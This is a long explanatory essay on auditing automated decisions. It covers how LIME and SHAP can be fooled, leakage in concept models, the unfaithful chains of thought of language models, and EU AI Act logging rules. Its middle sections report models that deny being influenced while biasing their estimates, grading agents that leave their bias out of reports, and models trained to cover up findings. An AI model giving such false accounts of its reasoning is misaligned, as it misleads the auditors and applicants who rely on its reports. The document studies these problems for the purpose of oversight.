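LIME and SHAP both run the model on many altered copies of a case. LIME adds random noise to the values and fits a simple additive model to the outputs. SHAP replaces some of the values with typical ones and estimates Shapley values from the results. Many of these copies look unlike any real case, and a dishonest firm can exploit this.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases by race or gender alone but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked like one of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use to probe a model. On data about criminal defendants, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in every test case, and SHAP did so in 84 percent of cases. On German loan data, the figures were 91 and 85 percent. When the models switched to two harmless features, the disguise worked less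 well against SHAP, removing race from first place in only 67 percent of the cases about defendants. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features when no single one stands out. The models built to fool SHAP also sometimes mistook real cases for altered ones, so on the loan data the disguised model made the same decision as the openly biased one in only 80 percent of cases. Slack and colleagues designed these models to be as biased as possible, so the experiment shows that such deception can work but doesn't show whether lenders practise it.

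Tests of faithfulness that also use unrealistic inputs can be fooled in the same way. Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that uses only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar in those features, and checks whether their outputs predict the output being explained. They report that AXE detects this kind of manipulation every time. But AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, and a proxy can predict the output even if the model doesn't use it. In the earlier example, 90 percent of one group lived in one district and 90 percent of the other group lived in the other. If a model decided by group alone, district would predict its decisions with 90 percent accuracy.

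A firm can also mislead people without disguising its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no uniquely correct explanation exists, even for someone who knows everything the algorithm does, so a firm can choose one that nobody can contest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a firm can often pick a counterfactual explanation that leaves out a sensitive feature.

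For example, the scorecard with points for district refused only people from the South with a poor payment history, who had 110 points and needed 130. A better payment history would have given them 140 points, and living in the North would have given them 150. The lender can cite poor payment history in every refusal letter. That reason is true for each applicant and passes the test of changing the cited factor, but nobody would learn from the letters that district counts.

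Researchers have developed ways to detect cherry-picked explanations, but *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* notes that these methods cannot, in general, rule out misleading explanations altogether. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that firms can make an unfair model look fair even if all its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model.

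### Models whose steps are the explanation

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and that people should design models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether such decisions ever really need an opaque model, and says that most people who use machine learning don't even try to build an interpretable one that is equally accurate.

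This reply is strong when the inputs already have names, as in lending. If a scorecard predicts default as well as a neural network does, the lender gains little from the network and can no longer show applicants the actual calculation. With a scorecard, the lender still needs a baseline to give reasons and can still choose which true counterfactual to mention, but an auditor with the table of points can check both.

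The reply is weaker for photos and free text. An additive model of a photo would give points to individual pixels, and a table of a million pixel weights is no easier to read than a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They note that people had made this claim about attention before the experiments cast doubt on it.

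### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models try to bring readable steps to images and similar data. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them as two parts in sequence:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, turns the input x into scores ĉ for concepts that people named in advance. The second part, f, computes the output ŷ from these scores alone. Suppose an insurer uses such a model to decide from a photo whether a damaged car is worth repairing. The concepts might be "windscreen cracked", "door dented" and "airbag deployed". A claims handler can read the scores, correct a wrong one, and run f again.

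In this design, a score can contain more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call leakage. This can happen even though the design seems to satisfy the argument from trace to explanation, because the record is short, the output depends on it, and the steps have names. Suppose the car's age matters, since an old car is seldom worth repairing, but the model has no concept for age. During training, the first part may learn to give dented doors a score of 0.97 on old cars and 0.91 on new ones, and the second part may learn to write off a car if the score is above 0.95. A claims handler who sees "door dented: 0.97" will think the model is very sure about the dent, when the score is 0.97 rather than 0.91 because the car is old.

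*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates leakage with a model meant to recognise whether a person is male. The model encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps it predict the answer. The paper adds that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly reduce the model's performance and can occur even when the concept scores are accurate.

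The usual test of faithfulness can miss leakage too. If an auditor changes the dent score from 0.97 to 0, the model no longer writes off the car, which seems to confirm that the dent was the reason. Changing the score to 0.91 is a better test. Both 0.97 and 0.91 mean that the door is dented, so the decision should stay the same, but in this example it changes.

Another method is to let the model use only concepts that have nothing to do with the decision, such as the car's colour. If it still predicts write-offs better than it could from the true colours, the colour scores must contain other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns this into a general measure by adding concepts step by step, from least to most relevant, and comparing the learned scores with the true values each time.

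### How far later designs help

One fix is to round each score to yes or no before the second part uses it, so that the second part can't distinguish 0.97 from 0.91. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information that gets through. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage remains with yes-or-no concepts. In the insurance example, the first part could still answer "yes" to an unclear dent whenever the car is old.

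Other designs aim for higher accuracy but can make leakage worse. Concept embedding models (CEMs) replace each score with a list of numbers, which leaves more room for hidden information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in the plain design and three later ones. Its first measure is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the output than their true values do. Its second is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true values do.

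| Design | Leakage about the output | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from a single training run for each design, so small differences may not mean much. *Measuring What Matters* explains that the energy-based version scores so low because it predicts the output from the image rather than from its concepts. The low score is therefore not evidence of a near-perfect repair, though the concepts themselves may well be clean.

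Several other designs have a similar bypass, which gives the second part extra information from the input alongside the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct route for leakage and notes that restricting these models to their concepts can make them much less accurate.

Part of the difficulty is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. A model that needs the car's age but has no concept for it will be less accurate unless the information gets through some other way. The insurer could add "car more than ten years old" to the list, which would remove one cause of leakage and put the real reason in the record. For many tasks, though, nobody knows all the relevant concepts in advance.

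If a model has a bypass, an auditor can measure how much it matters by switching it off and counting the decisions that change. If 300 of 10,000 write-off decisions change, the named concepts cannot fully explain those 300. For the other 9,700, the concept scores were enough to produce the same decision, but the auditor would still need to test whether those scores contain anything besides the concepts.

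## Written reasoning from language models

A language model can write its steps in ordinary sentences, so it doesn't need the predefined list of concepts that makes a concept bottleneck model's steps readable. Many current models write these steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A language model produces its written reasoning the same way it produces its answer, one token at a time. It computes each token from the question and everything it has written so far. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, put a marker between the reasoning and the answer, but they generate the text before and after the marker in the same way.

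### Working memory and stated reasons

Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose monthly debt payments exceed 36 percent of income, and uses a language model to check applications. An applicant earns 3,200 euros a month and pays 410, 275 and 595 euros on three loans. Before refusing the application, the model writes that the payments total 1,280 euros, that this is 40 percent of income and over the limit, and that the applicant's two job changes in three years are also a concern.

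The total of 1,280 serves as working memory, because the model can use it to compute the next sentences. If an auditor changes it to 960 and lets the model continue from there, the model will probably write 30 percent and approve the application. If the auditor instead deletes the remark about job changes, the model will probably still refuse, since the ratio is over the limit. If so, the total is a step in this decision and the remark is not, but an auditor can't tell that from the wording. Both sentences also serve as an account of why the bank refused.

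How much working memory a model needs depends on the task. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing any reasoning. In one test, they followed chains of lookups, such as finding a person's manager, then that manager's office, then the city the office is in. The best models could reliably follow five or six links. Many decisions about loans or job applications need no more than that, so a model could make them without written reasoning and still write a page of reasons.

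Researchers have tested the two roles separately since 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early experiments. Lanham and colleagues tested the chain of thought's role as working memory by cutting chains short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes into them. The effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. Turpin and colleagues tested its role as a statement of reasons. They put misleading features into the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and these changed the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought.

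### How often models mention a hint

Most later experiments follow Turpin's design. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. They answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. A separate language model, acting as judge, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model explained very little of the variation. The type of hint mattered more:

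| Hint | Share of switches in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint always put the wrong answer first in the list, and it changed too few answers to compare. Among the other hints, models acknowledged those about rule-breaking most often and those involving social pressure least often. This is awkward for auditors, because a senior colleague's opinion is more likely to influence a real decision than a stolen answer key is.

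In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the same six types of hint and found much lower acknowledgement rates: 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since then, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements.

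The choice of criterion can greatly change the measured rate of acknowledgment. Young also searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and used a panel of judges only when there were none. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 98.9 percent of cases by this method, but in only 68.3 percent according to the main judge, which looked for signs that the reasoning depended on the hint. The model evidently wrote about many hints without presenting them as reasons. Some of the switches in answers may also have been accidental, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

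Hint tests may be less useful for newer models. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Leakage* that recent models often ignore the hints, so there is no influence to acknowledge. More recent experiments therefore look for influences that still affect these models.

### Preferences in emails and files

One such influence is the user's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added information about the user's views, either as a short summary or as raw material like emails and browsing history. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as when an agent looks something up. They counted only cases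 in which the model had taken no firm position without this information.

In all four conditions, the answers followed the user's views at fairly similar rates, between 43 and 58 percent. But every model was less likely to write in its chain of thought that it was tailoring its answer when the information came from a tool than when the user had supplied it, and less likely when it had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The difference between the user's message and the tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In a separate test of whether models could infer the preference from the raw material, all 11 that took part identified it correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

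Gema and colleagues calculate how often a model adapts its answer without recording this:

unrecorded adaptation = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60 percent of those do not record it, an auditor reading the logs would miss the influence in 30 percent of all cases (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

Instructions helped little. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two routes by at most 7 percentage points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the model more often adapted without recording it when the information was in the user's message.

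These rates depend on a judge model's assessment of each text. A second judge found more recorded decisions for every model but confirmed the main pattern. For firms that use agents, the pattern matters more than the exact rates, because agents get much of their information through tools. The bank's agent in the earlier example would receive both the fraud service's verdict and the customer's transactions through tools.

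### Estimates that drift towards a preferred answer

A model's own preferences can also bias its answers. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Other runs reversed the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was at stake, so about half of the answers should have fallen on each side.

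About 90 percent of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the good cause. If unbiased answers split evenly, about 80 of every 100 answers were biased and the other 20 split 10 and 10. On the same assumption, only 16 of every 100 answers from GPT-5.6 were biased.

In one run, an estimate below 40 million from Claude Opus 4.6 would help the good cause. Its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million as it kept finding reasons to assume fewer spots per giraffe. It repeatedly wrote that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest estimate. A small Qwen model in the same situation wrote openly that it should aim for a number on the good side.

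A single answer doesn't show whether the bet influenced it, since an unbiased estimate could also fall on the good side. Betley and colleagues therefore compare the number of biased answers with the kinds of text that accompany them, and assume that as few denials as possible are false. Suppose 90 of 100 answers fall on the good side and 80 of the 100 must be biased. If 30 of the 90 texts contain an admission of the influence, 20 don't mention it and 40 contain a denial, the first two groups can account for at most 50 biased answers. At least 30 of the denials must then be false. By this method, a large share of the biased answers from Claude models came with a denial, while those from Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often came with an admission.

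The bet is artificial, but a more realistic question produced a similar bias. Users who were thinking of investing in a named AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. They often wrote that they had a conflict of interest, but rarely wrote that it had affected their estimate.

In another test, coding agents graded responses that all came from one model, although the file attributed them to several. Every agent gave higher marks to responses labeled with a more capable model's name, and the agents mostly left this out of their reports to the user. An agent that grades job applicants' written answers for a firm could likewise favor applicants from prestigious universities without reporting it.

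Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank developers. They designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models first, which makes those models look worse. A model that shows little bias may also just have weaker preferences about the outcome.

### Loan and hiring decisions

Arcuschin and others found unfaithful reasoning in 2025 without planting any hint. They asked models whether one thing was greater than another and, separately, whether the second was greater than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looks for factors that change decisions about people but do not appear among the stated reasons.

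One method starts with a language model that reads some applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, it writes two versions of every application that differ, ideally, only in that factor. The model under test decides on both. Some decisions will differ by chance, so the method checks whether the differences mostly go in one direction. Suppose the model approves only version A in 196 of 2,500 pairs and only version B in 104. Chance would have split these 300 pairs about evenly, so the factor probably matters. The approval rate is 92/2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points, higher for version A. Another model then checks how often the tested model's reasoning mentions the factor in the pairs where the decisions differ. If the rate is 30 percent or less, the method reports the factor as an unstated influence.

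Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the applications differed only in a single sentence about religion. The model refused one, writing that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

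A loan officer who read only one of the texts would see an ordinary argument about debt. The ratio might pass the test of changing the cited factor, because a lower ratio could well have led to approval in the refused case. But the text still left out how the refused applicant differed from the approved one.

Other unstated influences included formal writing and good English, which raised approval rates by up to 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points respectively in one of Google's Gemma models. The gender and ethnicity effects found across the three tasks (lending, hiring and university admissions) all favoured women and minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues note that a factor can be a legitimate criterion even if the reasoning omits it, and that the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended factor. To check the method, they instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly,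 and the method detected 85 percent of them.

A model with few unstated influences can still be unfair. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions, largely because it often wrote about applicants' backgrounds. Writing that ethnicity was irrelevant counted as citing ethnicity, even if the statement was false. The method tests whether a factor comes up in the reasoning, so an auditor assessing fairness should also look at the differences in decisions.

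Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found a similar gap in hiring. They gave models real résumés with names changed to suggest a different race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. With little other context, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the prompt included details about a real company, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates to interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates.

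When the models had to write their reasoning before deciding, this difference disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.) The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then switched on Claude 4 Sonnet's trained reasoning and examined 63 résumés for which changing the name had changed the model's decision. None of the reasoning mentioned the bias.

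### Describing a method the model did not use

All these experiments infer what influenced a model from its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside a model instead. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

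The researchers traced the computation and found that the model used a different method. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from the many explanations in its training data, and had separately learned to do it.

The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so it could not have used the explanation as working memory. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, it could have used those numbers, and the school method might have correctly described what it did. The example shows that a model can give a false account of its own computation, but not that a chain of thought written before the answer is equally unreliable.

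### Three views on what the text is worth

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation of a model's answer. Its best argument is that a network spreads its computation over many parallel paths, as in the addition example, while a text goes through one step after another. Even a text with no false statements therefore has to leave out most of the computation, and readers can't tell from the text what is missing.

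METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more optimistic view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It points out that the usual hints are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything. When its researchers made the hints too complicated to use without written reasoning, the models almost always wrote down how they were using them. A model that needs working memory for a task has to write the relevant steps in the text. On this view, the chain of thought is good evidence about complicated behaviour, such as planning a multi-step fraud, even if it is poor evidence about a slight preference for one applicant.

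*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory of accountability in which people must justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum judges the reasons they give because it cannot observe their thoughts. The paper proposes that auditors treat a model's stated reasons in the same way, but does not claim that the model is morally responsible. It argues that even a reason written after the fact can show which norms the model has learned and help auditors trace them to the training data.

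Researchers trained three small models on examples that justified breaking social norms, then gave them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. In one case, an auditor had to decide whether to disclose that executives had intervened in a decision. The original LLaMA model chose to disclose it and cited transparency. After the training, the model chose to report that the investigation had found no problems, to protect the company's reputation. Two researchers who didn't know which version had written each response classified 85 percent of the trained version's reasons as self-interested. The sample had 180 responses divided among nine conditions, so this is about 17 of 20 responses.

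Much of the disagreement between Barez and METR depends on whether a model needs written reasoning to do the task. An auditor can partly check this by having the model decide the same cases again without writing any reasoning. If its decision is unchanged on 98 of 100 loan applications, it didn't need the reasoning for most of them, and the reasoning could easily be a rationalisation. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is why they found no trace of bias in models' written reasoning about hiring, where plausible reasons are easy to produce, and that reasoning on harder tasks may be more faithful.

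But written reasoning can be necessary and still incomplete, as Arcuschin and colleagues emphasise. In the giraffe example, the model probably needed the text to multiply large numbers, so the intermediate estimates were real steps. A reader who sees them fall from 54 million to 36 million has good reason to be suspicious. The statements about honesty next to those estimates were misleading. The example supports METR's view of the numbers and Barez's view of the stated reasons.

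The more practical test is whether people or programs detect an influence better with the text than without it. Gema and colleagues gave two monitoring models the answers, with and without the chain of thought. The chain of thought detectably helped the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message. When the preference came from a tool, only the older and weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited. Betley and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell when the donation had influenced an estimate, and found Claude models generally the hardest to monitor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor, so results from older models may be too favourable.

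None of this directly refutes the accountability view, because that view doesn't require faithful reasons and can even use unfaithful ones. In the religion example, the bank would have refused one applicant, citing their debt ratio, while approving another with the same ratio. A court could object to this inconsistency without knowing anything about the model's internal computation. However, it would need both files, and an applicant normally sees only one.

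Judging a system by its stated reasons is also risky. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models trained to break norms gave explicit and consistent justifications for harmful choices, and they note that such justifications are harder to contest than vague or contradictory ones. The reasons also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, all three versions of LLaMA, including the one that had learned self-interested reasons, cited moral principles in every response in the sample. An auditor who reads such reasons without seeing the prompt may attribute to the model what is mostly an effect of the prompt.

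When auditing individual decisions, it is safest to give more weight to what the text mentions than to what it omits. A chain of thought that gives an applicant's religion as a reason for refusal is a serious lead that justifies further tests. Given the results for loans and hiring, the absence of religion from the text is almost no evidence that it played no part. Intermediate numbers are more useful than either, because an auditor can check the arithmetic and, with access to the full text, change a number and see what the model then produces.

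### What a deployer can record

The bank in these examples may not have the full text of the model's reasoning. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can store every token, but if it uses a closed model through a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, it often gets only a summary. In 2025, both companies also introduced encrypted reasoning, which the customer stores as unreadable data and sends back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

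| What the provider returns | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Read it, change a step and let the model continue |
| Summary | Read it, but not test whether the answer depended on a particular sentence |
| Encrypted reasoning | Ask the provider to decrypt it, if the provider still has the key |
| Answer only | Compare it with answers to altered inputs |

A model uses its original reasoning as working memory when it computes an answer. A summary of that reasoning does not play this role, so changing a sentence in the summary would not change the answer. The summary can also misdescribe the reasoning, even if the reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

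Summaries can also make the reasoning look better than it was. Betley and colleagues compared summaries with the original reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8 in the donation test. The original reasoning typically contained claims of honesty and almost never acknowledged the influence of the bet. The summaries sometimes left out these claims, and sometimes stated that the threshold had affected the estimate when the original did not. They therefore reflected the model's behaviour more accurately than the original reasoning did. This might help a user who wants to know about the bias, but it would mislead an auditor who needs to know what the model wrote.

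Storing only the final answer loses even more information. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rates were 93 percent and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large enough that a bank keeping only the answer may delete the only mention of an influence on the decision.

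A deployer should therefore store whatever reasoning it receives and label it as full text or summary. It should also keep the encrypted block, if there is one, because a court or regulator might later get the provider to decrypt it. The other items needed for replay, such as the prompt and the model version, become more important when the reasoning is missing. An auditor can still use them to rerun the decision with a different name or religion for the applicant and compare the results, as long as the provider keeps that model version available.

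The deployer can also give the model a smaller part in the decision. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program, which then calculates the answer. The bank could have the model extract the applicant's income and debt payments, and have ordinary software calculate the sum and the ratio and apply the 36 percent limit. This design would ensure that the recorded numbers are steps in the decision, whatever the provider does with the chain of thought.

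This approach works only for rules that someone can write as a program, and Young notes that it does not extend to open-ended reasoning. The model would also still decide what counts as a debt payment. If it missed a 275-euro loan more often for some groups of applicants than for others, the software would apply the formula correctly to incomplete figures and produce the wrong ratio. An auditor would have to compare the extracted figures with the original documents to find the error.

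## What the law requires to be recorded, shown and explained

Legislators impose three duties that people often confuse: to record what a system did, to show the record to an authority, and to explain a decision to the person it affects. The law also determines how much must be recorded and who may see it. Meeting one duty does not guarantee meeting the others. A bank could store the prompt, model version and written reasoning for every loan application and still send applicants letters that don't help them understand its decisions. Another lender might give every applicant a clear and correct reason but have no record left to show a regulator a year later.

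### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists one group, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help authorities decide who gets public benefits. Annex I covers another group, AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate law on vehicle approval, so its logging rules would not directly apply to a vehicle like the one in Tempe.

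According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
- helping the provider, which develops or markets the system, to monitor it after the sale;
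- helping the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor its operation.

These purposes do not include explaining a decision to an applicant. A log designed for these purposes might show that a credit model started refusing twice as many people in March, but not why it refused a particular person.

The duty in Article 12 starts on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments passed in 2026, postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. As of October 2026, no lender has to comply with Article 12 yet.

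Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives a nearly identical one for deployers. If a bank uses a model that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may control all the logs, in which case the bank has none to keep.

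Six months is short compared with how long a dispute can take. The data protection commissioner in Hesse took 20 months to decide on OQ's complaint about her credit score, and a lender that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left by then. An "appropriate" period for credit decisions arguably has to be longer, but the Act gives no figure. Data protection law also limits how long firms can keep these logs, because they are personal data about applicants, which firms may not keep longer than they need. In the US, Regulation B sets a fixed period, requiring lenders to keep consumer applications, and any recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

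Providers must also keep technical documentation, a duty that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists separately from keeping logs. The documentation describes the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises for and how relevant its different parameters are. The provider must keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market. A firm may therefore still be able to show how its scorecard worked long after it has lost the record of who was refused.

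### Do "events" include weights, costs or reasoning?

The Act does not define "event". *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines it as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Its examples are changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality.

Under this definition, each time Uber's software reclassified the woman in Tempe would be an event, and arguably the failure to brake would be too. It is less clear whether the score it calculated for a manoeuvre it rejected is an event. Calculating any number changes a computer's state in some sense, but if that were enough, each of a language model's trillions of multiplications would also be an event. No provider could log them all, so somebody has to choose which to record.

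For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Suppose a lender uses an approved scorecard and refuses an applicant who scores 580 points. A log with the version number, the type of application and the result could be enough to verify both. The log would not need to include the 180, 210 and 190 points that make up the total, although the applicant would ask about them.

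A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), covers the technical side of logging. It lists many things that logs can include, such as inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of the "model state", but providers choose which events to log according to risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the draft requires logs to capture error codes and their severity, how the system handled the error, and context such as time stamps and component identifiers. These details would help an engineer find out why a system crashed, but would not help much in explaining why a system refused the wrong person when no technical error occurred.

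Putting the two drafts together, the main kinds of intermediate artifact would probably fare as follows:

| Artifact | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Input and output for one case | In the log, if the provider considers them relevant to a risk |
| Table of points, or a network's weights | Not in the log, though a change to them is an event; the documentation describes them |
| Costs and rejected alternatives | In the log only if the provider's risk assessment calls for them |
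| Chain of thought | Unclear; it is text that the model generates, but the provider may treat only the final answer as the system's output |

The international draft limits the provider's discretion by requiring the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log. A provider that leaves out rejected alternatives would need documented criteria that justify the omission, and an auditor could challenge those criteria. The draft also notes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason to review the selection after the first complaints arrive.

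*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or nominal oversight. If a loan officer confirmed 200 refusals in an hour without opening a file, each log entry would still show a correct input, a correct output and a human approval. An auditor would also need to know which documents the officer opened, and for how long. This argument supports a broader reading of "events", but it extends the log to the people around the model, not to the model's weights or costs.

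### The minimum log for face recognition

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. The log must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

If police in the EU ran a search like the one that led to Francisco Arteaga, this log would show the photo, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. It would not have to contain the similarity scores or the other candidates, which could matter most to the defence. It also would not have to include inputs that led to no match. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active, so a camera at a railway station might log a whole day as one use. An auditor could then see every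 match from that day but not how many faces the system had checked, and so could not calculate the share it flagged.

### Two unfinished standards

Neither logging standard was final by the summer of 2026. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Leon Smith (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft. He explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical content and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the international text 2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft.

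The European standard matters more legally, because authorities may presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding requirements. This "presumption of conformity" is not automatic. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a published standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. The listing for prEN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the standard is published then, the Commission's review and the providers' preparations will have to fit into the six months before the first duties start.

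Publication could come sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, but the committee would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If the logging standard took this route, a convincing objection that it neglects individual decisions would not change the first version.

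Under the draft, the provider sets each system's level of traceability according to the hazardous situations the system could create. The first criterion is whether the harm would be irreversible. If it would, the provider has to keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it to its cause. "Harm" includes economic interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected is unaware of it. A discriminatory credit model might qualify, and because such discrimination can take years to discover, the provider would then have to keep the logs for much longer than six months. However, the provider makes the assessment itself and has an interest in finding that its system's harms are reversible.

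### Showing the record to an authority

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the market surveillance authorities that enforce it in each country can obtain different materials under different conditions:

| Material | Condition for access |
|---|---|
| Logs | A reasoned request, and the provider controls the logs |
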